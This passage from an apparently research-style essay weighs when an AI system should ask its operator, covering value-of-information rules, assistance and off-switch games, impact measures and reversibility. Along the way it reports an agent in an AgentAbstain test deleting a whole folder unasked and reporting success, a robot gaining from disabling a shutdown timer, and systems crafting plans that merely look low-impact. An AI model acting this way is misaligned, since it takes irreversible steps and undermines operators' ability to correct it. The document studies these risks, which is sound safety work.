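Many researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, which provides a partial test of such predictions. They give a model a description of a real person and compare its answers with that person's own. In one well-known study, which *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarises, Park and colleagues built agents for 1,052 Americans and tested them on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Agents built from two-hour interviews matched people's answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Agents built only from demographic details did worse.

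*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) showed that a high score of this kind can be misleading. If most people give similar answers to a question, a model can score well by predicting the average answer for everyone. The paper therefore compared language models with a baseline that predicts the mean answer of the other participants to each question, using no information about the person. It also measured how much of the difference between each person's answer and the average the models could explain. It used four datasets: the Megastudy, a set of 18 recent studies; Twin-2K-500, a long survey whose participants answered some questions twice; a survey from the 2016 American election; and SocSci210, a collection of social science experiments.

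| Data and model | People | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 1,728 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 2,057 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey, GPT-3 | 4,256 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a model trained on similar studies | 55,751 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy is out of 100, and scores are comparable only within a row. The numbers of people refer to the last column. In all four collections, the baseline that had no information about the person was more accurate than the model given a description of them.

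People are also inconsistent, which limits how well anything can predict them. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again after about four weeks. About 61% of the variation around the average answers was stable, and the rest was noise that no predictor could have explained. The model explained 5.3% of the variation, or about 9% of the stable part, so most of what it failed to predict was stable.

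More information about each person helped only a little. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of the differences between people with no description of the person, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the full record of the person's earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, though both are now well behind the best models. A simple statistical model explained 9% from the same records, but it was also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

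Some of this supports Christiano's proposal. The baseline requires other people's answers to the same question, which a system usually won't have when it has a new question for its operator. Language models can estimate the average answer without them. Across 133 Megastudy questions, the correlation between GPT-4.1's average predictions and people's average answers was 0.77. Knowing that people care more about brains than about wind is this kind of knowledge about people in general. The models predict poorly where an operator differs from most people.

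### Where the predictions go wrong

The errors are largest for people whose answers are far from average. Ahn and colleagues found that the model's predictions stayed close to the average even for these people. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that when someone's answer is 30 points above average on a 100-point scale, the prediction rises by only four or five points.

In Twin-2K-500, stable differences between people on particular questions accounted for 54.8% of the variation, while a general tendency to give higher or lower answers accounted for only 6.4%. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do and coriander less. This suggests that most of the errors don't come from a small group of unusual people. The model recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Real answers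 are therefore very useful when a question comes up again, but there is no earlier answer to use when the question is new.

Errors also depend on the type of question. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered question-specific differences between people that accounted for 13.4% of the variation, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions where people differed almost as consistently. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the descriptions lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

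Answers to unfamiliar questions are even harder to predict. *Probable but Not Valid* describes a model that Kim and Lee trained on the General Social Survey. It predicted missing answers well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. In SocSci210, one trained model explained 7.6% of individual differences in the studies it had learned from and 0.7% in new ones, which is the pattern Yudkowsky worried about.

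These studies bear more directly on the weak claim than on the strong one. They show that current methods often predict individuals inaccurately, but a 20-point error about someone's taste in music would not be catastrophic. None measures how often a model would wrongly predict that its operator approves of something terrible.

If such errors are rare, occasional queries may not reveal them. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and asks the operator about a random 1% of them. If its predictions of the operator's answers would be disastrously wrong in ten of the 10,000, the chance that the roughly 100 real queries include any of those ten is about 10%. Even if all 100 answers match the predictions, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 300 decisions in 10,000.

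The system could ask more often when it is unsure of a prediction, but consistency is a poor guide to whether a prediction is right. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) asked simulated respondents the same questions 20 times and found that 23 of 31 models matched or exceeded a published consistency figure for real people. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave almost identical answers across ten runs. A model that gives the average answer every time will look certain even when an operator's view differs from that answer.

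## The case for asking only when the answer is worth the interruption

An AI system doesn't always need to ask when it can't predict its operator's answer. Suppose a system painting a car estimates that the operator probably wants a gloss finish, but might want a matt one. If a mistake means repainting the whole car, the question is worth a minute of the operator's time. If the car is a film prop that will be blown up the next day, it probably isn't. Decision theorists handle such cases by having the system estimate how much better it would do with an answer, and ask only if that gain outweighs the burden of interrupting someone.

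### How much an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning an answer before acting. Let U measure how good the result is, which depends both on the system's action and on what the operator wants. Then

V = E[max U] − max E[U]

where E is an average over everything the operator might want, weighted by probability, and max picks the best available action. In the first term, the system learns the answer and then chooses its action. In the second, it has to choose without knowing. If a query costs c, the system asks when V is greater than c.

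Suppose there is a 70% chance that the operator wants gloss, and the wrong finish causes a loss of 100. If the system doesn't ask, it should choose gloss, with an expected loss of 30. A reliable answer removes that loss, so V is 30. If the wrong finish causes a loss of only 1, V falls to 0.3, although the system is just as uncertain. If c is 1, the system should ask only in the first case.

The engineer Ronald Howard set out this way of valuing information in 1966, building on earlier work in statistics. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea from there to present-day AI agents and points out that a question's value should depend on when the agent asks it. For example, an answer about which paint finish to use is worth much less after the paint has dried.

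*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to office software. Its program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Suppose doing the right thing is worth 1, doing the wrong thing 0, and asking first 0.8 because it interrupts the user. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is higher. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.6, the range for asking shrinks to between 40% and 60%. Users could set either these values or the thresholds.

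### Assistance games

LookOut was uncertain about one goal at a time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed designing robots to be uncertain about human preferences in general. It described what is now called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both score points according to the human's preferences, but only the human knows what those are. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences the human might have. The robot doesn't need a rule for asking questions, because answers help it to score.

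Suppose a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the robot's best choice without asking is 50 of each, which always scores 50. If it learned θ exactly, it would score about 67.8 on average, so V, the gain from learning θ, is about 17.8. But if it learned only which item the human prefers, it would already average 67.5. Asking that one question provides nearly all of the benefit, because more precise knowledge would rarely change what the robot makes. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this principle to train AI systems with fewer queries, choosing those that help the system find a good way to act rather than trying to reduce uncertainty everywhere.

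*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to permission. A robot can take an action of uncertain value U, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let a human decide. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, the robot's gain from letting the human decide is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 40. Acting without permission gains 5 on average. A human who always decides correctly would block the bad cases and raise the average to 9, so Δ, the gain from asking, is 4. If the human decides wrongly 10% of the time, Δ falls to 2.7. Above an error rate of about 31%, Δ is negative and the robot does better by not asking. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch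 it off. A less obvious case is a tired operator who starts approving requests carelessly, which gives a system of this kind less reason to ask.

Shah, Russell and others developed assistance games further. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts them with the common method of training AI assistants on human ratings. That method favours single replies that people rate highly, which discourages an assistant from asking people what they meant.

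### Pricing ten thousand questions

In an invented example of the rule, a system has noticed 10,000 distinctions that its instructions leave open. For each one, it can take its default action, which loses L if the distinction matters to the operators (probability p), or take precautions, which lose 2,000 if they are needless. Without an answer, the default is the better choice at the values below, with an expected loss of pL. A reliable answer would remove this loss, so V = pL.

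| Distinctions | p | L | V | Ask if c = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,990 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | No |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | Yes |

The system asks ten questions, which take 20 minutes at two minutes each. The interruptions count as a loss of 10, and the distinctions it doesn't ask about have a combined expected loss of about 100. Asking about everything would mean a loss of 10,000, and asking nothing would have an expected loss of about 2,100.

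If a more capable system noticed another million distinctions of the first kind, it would still ask only ten questions. This is the main attraction of the approach. However, a million losses of 0.01 add up to 10,000, so it might be worth asking a broader question that settles many small points at once, if the operator can answer it soundly.

The rule doesn't limit the number of questions when they are all valuable. If all 10,000 distinctions had p = 0.2 and L = 1,000, the system would ask 10,000 questions, because each would avoid an expected loss of 200 and c is only 1. Answering them would take one operator more than eight 40-hour weeks. If c rises as the operator tires, the system will stop earlier but leave valuable questions unasked. The approach therefore depends on most distinctions being unimportant.

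The more serious problem is a wrong estimate. Suppose one of the 10,000 distinctions is whether the paint is poisonous, and the system estimates the probability that this matters at 0.0001. With L = 1,000, V is 0.1, so the system never asks. It uses the poisonous paint and loses 1,000. The operator has received ten sensible questions and has no sign that another was missing.

The estimates don't have to be precise. At L = 1,000, the system asks whenever p is above 0.001, so it would still ask about one of the ten important distinctions if it put p at 0.002 instead of 0.2. But the system chooses its questions entirely from its estimates of probabilities and losses, which together amount to a rough model of what people value. The approach avoids the circularity argument only because the system starts with such a model.

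Designers could forbid the system to set any p below 0.002. The question about poison would have a value of 2, so the system would ask it, while the 9,990 minor questions would stay below the threshold. But this works only if the system knows how much is at stake. If it also believes that the harm from poisonous paint would be only 10, the value is 0.02 and it still doesn't ask. Christiano's random queries, at a rate of 1%, would almost certainly miss the question too.

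### When the prior is wrong

Most work on assistance games assumes that the prior is correct. In the original game both players know the prior, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that later papers make the same assumption. *The Off-Switch Game* warned designers to represent a robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one gets little done, but it left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

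Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a single programming error can remove a robot's reason to listen. In Carey's game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. A correctly built robot takes the safe action unless it learns that the risky one is worth 2. Getting an answer from the human raises its average payoff from 1 to 1.5, so the answer is worth 0.5.

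In one case in ten, however, the robot has a sign error and values the −50 outcome at 54. It then prefers the risky action whatever the human's preferences are, and it ignores the human's recommendation. No answer could change its choice, so it calculates that asking has zero value. The resulting losses average 2.5 per game, more than the human can gain even in the best case. Carey pointed out that more evidence doesn't help such a robot, because its beliefs don't converge on the truth.

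A distinction missing from the model has the same effect, since a system can't assign any value to a question it can't represent. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that infer a person's preferences from orders. Robots whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than they should have. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, and still did better than robots that followed every order. The paper therefore recommends erring towards a richer model. A richer model also gives a system that asks questions more distinctions to consider, so it helps only if the system can tell that most of the extra ones are unimportant.

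Milli and colleagues also proposed a way to detect features missing from a robot's model. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain its orders should nearly always obey the first order. If it finds no reason to, its model probably lacks something, and it should defer to the person. Carey objected to a related check, in which a robot follows orders for a while and then acts independently only if its model predicts them well. This check relies on the model it is supposed to test, so it can miss the model's faults. Suppose the model treats two different actions as one, and the person always chooses the better of the two. The robot's predictions look perfect, but when it acts alone it always takes the worse action.

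Carey preferred a small, separately verified shutdown mechanism that would work even if the rest of the system were wrong. This protects people who notice a problem, but it doesn't make the system ask the question that would have revealed a problem they missed.

Another possible reply is to do without a prior. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues developed learning methods for repeated assistance games in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). In their model, the human's preferences can change from round to round in any sequence fixed before play begins. They measure success by regret, the gap between the players' total score and that of the best joint strategy in hindsight. This approach removes the need to know in advance which preferences are likely. But the set of possible preferences still has to include the right ones, and a small average loss over many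 rounds doesn't rule out a fatal early mistake.

It is also hard to get a correct prior by observing people. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that methods for inferring preferences from behaviour are highly sensitive to many plausible errors in their assumptions about how people act. For example, a system that mistakes an operator's hurried choice for a considered one may misjudge what the operator values.

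*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection. An assistance game treats a person's utility function as unknown but assumes that one exists. If some values can't be compared, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there is no true function for the system to estimate. The paper adds that the prior over utility functions needs a justification, and that facts about people alone can't provide it. The objection is weaker for a system that paints cars than for one that governs a country, because an operator who can't rank liberty against equality can still say whether poisonous paint is acceptable.

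### Tests with language models

Language models are a practical source of rough priors. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash assign probabilities to what a user might want. For each possible question, the models predicted the likely answers and estimated how much each answer would improve the final decision. The agent asked the best question if its value exceeded a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acted without asking.

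The four tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing flights and shopping online. A correct answer earned 1 point in the animal task and 10 in the disease task. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost. The alternatives included agents that asked a fixed number of questions and agents that asked until they were confident enough, both of which the researchers had tuned by hand.

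Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a similar method on simulated cooking tasks. The agent had to respect unstated user preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied about 50% of them, nearly the same share as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. With such examples, it satisfied 56–59%. An agent trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. The improvement from the examples suggests that a better prior helps a system choose its questions and use the answers.

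In a separate test on ambiguous questions, the researchers compared agents using their method with agents that asked questions to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, the second group gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Agents using the researchers' method also asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer. Asking less makes sense for a question about a television series, where the user can correct a mistake with one more message, but not for an action that the user can't reverse.

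These results support the claim that systems ask fewer questions on ordinary tasks when they weigh each question's value against the interruption. The experiments don't test the case of the poisonous paint, in which the system is confidently wrong about what matters. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that trustworthy priors may not be available, and they simulated the user with a language model. Both methods also look only one question ahead, so they can miss a question that is useful only with a follow-up. For example, learning that a car is outdoors may not help unless the system then asks about the wind.

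The right penalty for asking a question is hard to set. Questions can take very different amounts of effort, so a single penalty for all of them will sometimes be wrong. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalizes an agent more for questions that are difficult to read or unlikely to be useful, and uses budgets to limit how often the agent asks.

### Who bears the cost of a typical guess

Even an accurate prior can serve some people badly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, modelled a system that knows how preferences vary across a population but not what a particular user wants. The user has n yes-or-no preferences. The system asks about k of them and guesses the rest. If B guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

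U = n − k − B,

so answering a question costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

If users belong to one of two groups with opposite typical preferences, an answer about one preference reveals something about a user's others, even though any of them may differ from what is typical for the group. For example, a traveller who picks a museum over a café may also like historical sites. A single question can be well worth asking when the groups are equally large and exceptions are rare, but it is better to ask nothing when exceptions are so common that the groups hardly differ.

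The result changes when one group is much larger. Suppose there are ten preferences, 90% of users belong to the majority, and each preference has a 10% chance of being an exception. Suppose also that a system that asks one question uses the answer to decide which group's preferences to assume. The model then gives these average utilities.

| | Majority user | Minority user | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
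| Ask nothing | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Ask one question | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

A system that maximises average utility asks nothing, because it correctly calculates that minority users are too few to justify asking everyone a question. The majority saves the effort of answering, and minority users get a result that is wrong on nine points out of ten.

Park and colleagues then gave more weight to the users who do worst. They tested this on 5,000 people's preferences among ten kinds of sushi, deducting 0.3 points of utility for each question. The best number of questions was four when only average utility counted, nine with a stronger aversion to inequality, and all ten with a still stronger one. In the theoretical model, however, where each question deducts a full point, the best number can rise and then fall back to zero as the aversion to inequality grows, because asking about everything leaves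 every user with a utility of 0.

The model assumes that the system knows the population perfectly and that questions bother every user equally. Real systems may serve unusual users less well, since the language models that Ahn and colleagues tested predicted answers close to the average even for people far from it. Such a system would ask an operator with uncommon values few questions about them, because it would rate those questions as hardly worth asking.

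## The case for asking only about large or irreversible effects

A system that weighs the value of each question has to estimate how much its operators care about the answer, and if the estimate is wrong, it can make a disastrous mistake without asking. Yudkowsky suggested a filter that might work without such estimates. The system avoids unnecessary changes and tells its operators about any large effects it still expects. A system painting cars would have to ask before it released self-replicating machines, even if it had no idea whether people would mind, because the machines would change so much.

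The approach assumes that large effects are easier to define than bad ones. Arbital's *Low impact* points out that a list of bad effects could have gaps, and that new gaps could open whenever the system gained new abilities. Yudkowsky (2015) added in *Safe impact measure* that a measure of impact on everything is an upper limit on the impact on anything people care about. A system that reports every large effect therefore reports every large bad one. Yudkowsky thought that even aliens with very different minds might devise a measure that people would consider safe.

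The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna pointed out in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that many imagined AI catastrophes are side effects of this kind. The system in Soares's paper, which might fill the world with smiling puppets, would have to report that plan because its effects would be so large. The operators could then reject it even if the system had never asked whether happy people need brains.

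### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about

In their exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky compared this filter with the instruction "do no harm". A system following that instruction predicts what its operators would consider harmful and avoids only that, so the operators have to trust predictions they never check. A low-impact system will sometimes avoid harmless effects and ask needless questions. Yudkowsky accepted those drawbacks because such a system would need to know much less about human values.

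Christiano doubted that this was an easier problem and proposed, in the comments on *Low impact*, that a system should learn to predict which changes people would call problematic. Suppose it can learn what makes a change big but not what makes one important, and 1% of big changes are important. It can then treat every big change as having a 1% chance of being important, and avoid or flag it accordingly. Christiano argued that this would work at least as well as first teaching the system a measure of impact. Learning also had a better track record than hand-written definitions, and Christiano didn't expect low impact to have a clean definition.

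Yudkowsky replied that people can check only a limited number of actions. In one example, each of ten checkers can do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day without getting careless, so the team can do 440. A catastrophic action that the system ranks 1,000th on its list of concerns will go ahead unchecked. If 1,000 big changes come up in a day, ten of them are important, and the ranking is no better than chance, the team will miss five or six of the ten. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's own proposal too, since a hand-written measure of size can't separate the ten from the rest either.

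Yudkowsky's other reply was that designers should understand the concept their system relies on. A learned concept of "big change" might fail in a strange case, much as a pattern of static can fool an image classifier, and the risk grows when the system can choose from new kinds of plans. Christiano also worried that more capable systems would propose cleverer plans designed partly to look low-impact. They disagreed mainly about whether designers should define impact themselves or leave it to a learning algorithm, and researchers have since tried to define it.

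### How an impact filter works

An impact filter needs a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise, a measure of how far the system's action departs from it, and a threshold above which the system asks. Most researchers have used the first two to calculate a penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave a simulated agent a total reward of

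r − βd

at each step, where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggested that a high value of the penalty could instead tell the system to get feedback from its designer. The rule is then to ask whenever d exceeds a threshold.

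If a filter used the obvious baseline, the world as it was when the task began, it would also ask about changes the system had nothing to do with. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Agents using this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise have eaten it and permanently changed the world from its starting state.

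Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have destroyed it. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if they had never acted. The paper recommends comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and following both possibilities forward to catch delayed effects. Doing nothing isn't always safe, however. If a system driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the measure wouldn't count coffee that the system spills on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

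The distance measure in that paper, relative reachability, counts the situations an action puts out of reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0)

Here R₀(s) is how easily the agent could reach state s from the baseline, and R₁(s) is how easily it can reach s after acting. A simpler measure, which only checks whether the agent can return to the baseline, scores breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred.

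Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which counts changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, the measure is

d = average over goals g of |V₀(g) − V₁(g)|

where V₀(g) and V₁(g) are the best results the agent could get on goal g from the baseline and after acting. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that makes itself harder to switch off gains ability. In five small simulated worlds, agents using this measure avoided every side effect the researchers tested, including pushing a crate into a corner from which they couldn't retrieve it. The researchers generated the goals at random, and as few as five were enough.

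### Sending a robot to fetch a box

An invented example shows what each measure counts. It builds on a case in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), where an agent pushes a box over a rug and dirties it. In our example, a robot's model of a building has four features with two values each: the box is in the storeroom or on the desk, the door is open or shut, the vase is whole or broken, and the rug is clean or dirty. The model therefore has 16 states. The robot can move the box and the door both ways, but it can't mend the vase or clean the rug.

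For attainable utility preservation, the robot has four other goals: the box on the desk, the door shut, the vase whole and the rug clean. Each is worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it and 0 if it can't. A robot that is switched off can't achieve any of them. The scores don't depend on how long a goal takes to achieve.

| Effect | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|
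| Moves the box to the desk | 0 | 0 |
| Opens the door | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Dirties the rug | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Breaks the vase and dirties the rug | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Disables a timer that was about to switch it off | 0 | 1 |

Breaking the vase puts eight of the 16 states out of reach, so its relative reachability score is 0.5. It also rules out one of the four goals, so its attainable utility preservation score is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot asks about the vase and the rug under either measure, but it asks about the timer only under attainable utility preservation. If the robot's model had no feature for the rug's cleanliness, it would dirty the rug without asking.

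### Whether the filter can do without values

Under premise 4 of the circularity argument, a system can't pick out the ambiguities that matter without knowing what its operators value. Neither formula includes what the operators value, so an impact filter seems to avoid this premise, but it also can't distinguish a vase from a speck of dust. If the robot's model also tracks one speck that it can't put back, there are 32 states, and moving the speck puts 16 of them out of reach. The score is 0.5, the same as for the vase. Using random goals doesn't help, because they are no more likely to concern vases than dust.

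A more capable system will track many more small effects of its actions. Yudkowsky noted that a one-gram weight on Earth very slightly accelerates the Moon, and that a sneeze can eventually rearrange the weather. A simple system may not model such effects, so its impact measure could work well in training. If it later learns that every action affects nearly everything, every action will score close to the maximum. A penalty based on the measure would then no longer influence the system's choices, and a filter based on it would make the system ask about everything. Lindner and colleagues also expected this problem to get worse as systems get better at predicting their actions' consequences.

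One remedy is to describe the world in broader terms, such as average rainfall instead of the position of each drop, though designers may not control how an advanced system represents the world. Another is to compare probabilities. A sneeze changes next year's weather, but it hardly changes the chance of a hurricane in any given place, so it would score close to zero. Yudkowsky worried that a measure limited to foreseeable effects might permit a system to release poison if it couldn't foresee who would be hurt. A measure that included the expected number of victims would catch this, but someone would have to choose to include that number.

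Measuring the size of an effect can require value judgements. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose control system minimises the mass of its waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Designers can weight the measure towards toxicity, and Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning such weights from human feedback, but both methods rely on people's values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents and adjusts the penalty's weight after each harmful or safe outcome, which requires judging which outcomes are harmful.

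Reading information can have irreversible effects, such as removing a change that the agent needs, and tests of agents' side effects can miss them. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out that recent tests focus on actions that change something and treat reading as wasteful at worst.

Intended effects are another difficulty. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that builds a house and then keeps its owner out, because a person moving in would count as a further impact. Arbital acknowledges that the line between welcome and harmful consequences may depend on values. Its fallback is to use the measure only to sort a plan's effects by size, so that operators hear about all the large ones. The system may then ask whether the owner can move in, but the answer is obvious and operators can give it in seconds. This is a good reply to the circularity argument, because the operators supply the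 values and the system only has to recognise which effects are large.

The reply doesn't cover small effects that matter a lot, such as deleting the only photograph of someone's grandmother. Relative reachability would flag the deletion if the system's model included the photograph, but it would also flag the loss of any temporary file. A measure of side effects also doesn't settle what the task means. An operator who asks for a car in "red" may care a lot about which red, though the choice changes little else.

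An impact filter therefore needs less knowledge of values than premise 4 suggests, but it does need some. Designers have to choose features broad enough to leave out the dust and detailed enough to include the photograph, though they don't need to know how people would rank a photograph against a vase. Turner and colleagues suggested using a few goals related to the system's work. An agent that had learned to handle vases, clean, and operate machinery would then be cautious about all three, without needing a list of everything that could go wrong.

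### Preferring actions that can be undone

A system also needs to ask fewer questions in advance if it chooses actions that its operators can reverse. Turner and colleagues made this argument about agents that are given the wrong goal. The designers can correct the goal later, but this helps only if the agent hasn't already broken the equipment.

Asking first is worth less when a mistake can be undone. In the earlier example of the car, a 30% chance of losing 100 made an answer about the finish worth 30. If the system applies a removable film instead of paint, a mistake might cause a loss of only 2. The answer is then worth 0.6, which is less than the loss of 1 from interrupting the operator, so the system can apply the film without asking and show the operator the result.

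OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar policy for AI agents: they should fill in missing details themselves but carefully control their effects on the real world. Agents don't always do this. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions went from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash, an older model, deleted it all without asking for confirmation and reported success. Moving the files to a holding folder first would have given the user time to object.

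*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions that a system may be able to learn which actions are reversible from the order in which things happen. For example, it would see vases break but not become whole again. For actions that can't be undone, Arbital proposes "abortable" plans, which include a way to stop safely at any point. For example, a system that had to use self-replicating machines would build in a command that switched off every copy.

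Letting a system take reversible actions without asking postpones some questions instead of removing them. Someone still has to check the result, and a mistake that nobody notices stays in place. An action can also become harder to reverse over time. A company can restore an old price list within a minute, but that won't undo a thousand orders already placed at the new prices.

### Asking once about the whole plan

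A system can also ask one question about a whole plan instead of one about each step. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), developed a version of this for a simulated robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Two others require moving a box and opening a door, and a slower one requires only opening the door. The robot hasn't been told which of these changes its user would allow, and it treats each as forbidden until the user permits it.

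The robot works out which plan would be best under each possible set of permissions. Between them, these plans involve the carpet, the door and two of the boxes, but not a third box or another door, so the robot never asks about those. This filter removes questions whose answers couldn't change what the robot does, so it doesn't have to judge whether people care about the answers. The robot also compares the combinations of permissions itself. But the filter relies on a complete list of features, and a system with many possible plans could still have many relevant questions.

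If the robot may interrupt its user only once, and ask about only a few features, it picks the set of features with the lowest worst-case regret, meaning how much better it could have done by asking about a different set. A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), looks for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

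The operators of Yudkowsky's genie also see its whole plan in advance, so they can judge the steps together. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A measure that compares each step with doing nothing penalises the agent for opening the door, even if the agent is about to close it. A filter using that measure would trigger a needless question, whereas a description of the whole plan would show that the vase is safe. Judging the whole plan can also reveal harm that no single step reveals. If each step is judged separately, a system that drains a pond one bucket at a time might never cross the threshold for asking.

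Approving a plan takes less time than approving each step only if the plan's description is short. At two minutes per answer, 50 separate approvals take 100 minutes. A one-page summary might take ten, but the system has to decide what to include, so it again needs a filter. Experiments would have to show whether people catch more mistakes in plans or in single steps. Plans also change as the work proceeds. If an agent finds a shop closed and decides to try one in another town, it has to judge whether the earlier approval still applies.

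## The case that questions die out as the system learns

A system that learns from each answer should need to ask less over time. An operator who has ruled out poisonous paint for one car shouldn't have to do so again for the next. Theorists have proved that such a learner can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as the person it learns from. The proofs hold only under certain conditions, several of which become harder to meet as systems grow more capable.

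### What it means to ask ever more rarely

The proofs cover a run of T steps, each of which is one decision. The number of queries is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, which means the share of steps with a query falls towards zero. For example, a system that makes about √T queries makes 100 over 10,000 steps and 1,000 over 1,000,000. The rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the total is ten times as large and keeps growing.

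The operator's workload also depends on how fast the system works. If the system takes 10,000 steps every day, it makes 100 queries on the first day and about five on the hundredth. At two minutes each, the first day's queries take the operator 3 hours 20 minutes. If the system instead starts at 10,000 steps a day and adds 20,000 each day, it makes 100 queries every day. If its speed doubles every month, the operator's load eventually grows by about 41% a month, even though the share of steps with a query keeps falling.

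### Asking about unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can't safely learn by trial and error. At each step it faces a situation, represented as a point in n-dimensional space. It either acts or asks its operator, called a mentor in the paper, who then shows what he or she would do. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, at that step. The agent never observes these probabilities.

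The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs. The agent's regret is how far its own chance falls short of the operator's:

R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, mₜ) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

where xₜ is the situation at step t, mₜ is what the operator would do, and yₜ is what the agent does. The goal is for both the regret and the query rate to approach zero as T grows.

An answer helps only if it carries over to other situations. The paper assumes that copying the operator's action from a similar situation changes the risk of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot.

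This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the regret of any agent with a sublinear number of queries approaches 1, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the operator would have been perfectly safe. The proof divides a line of possible situations into sections and lets the safe action in each one vary independently, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

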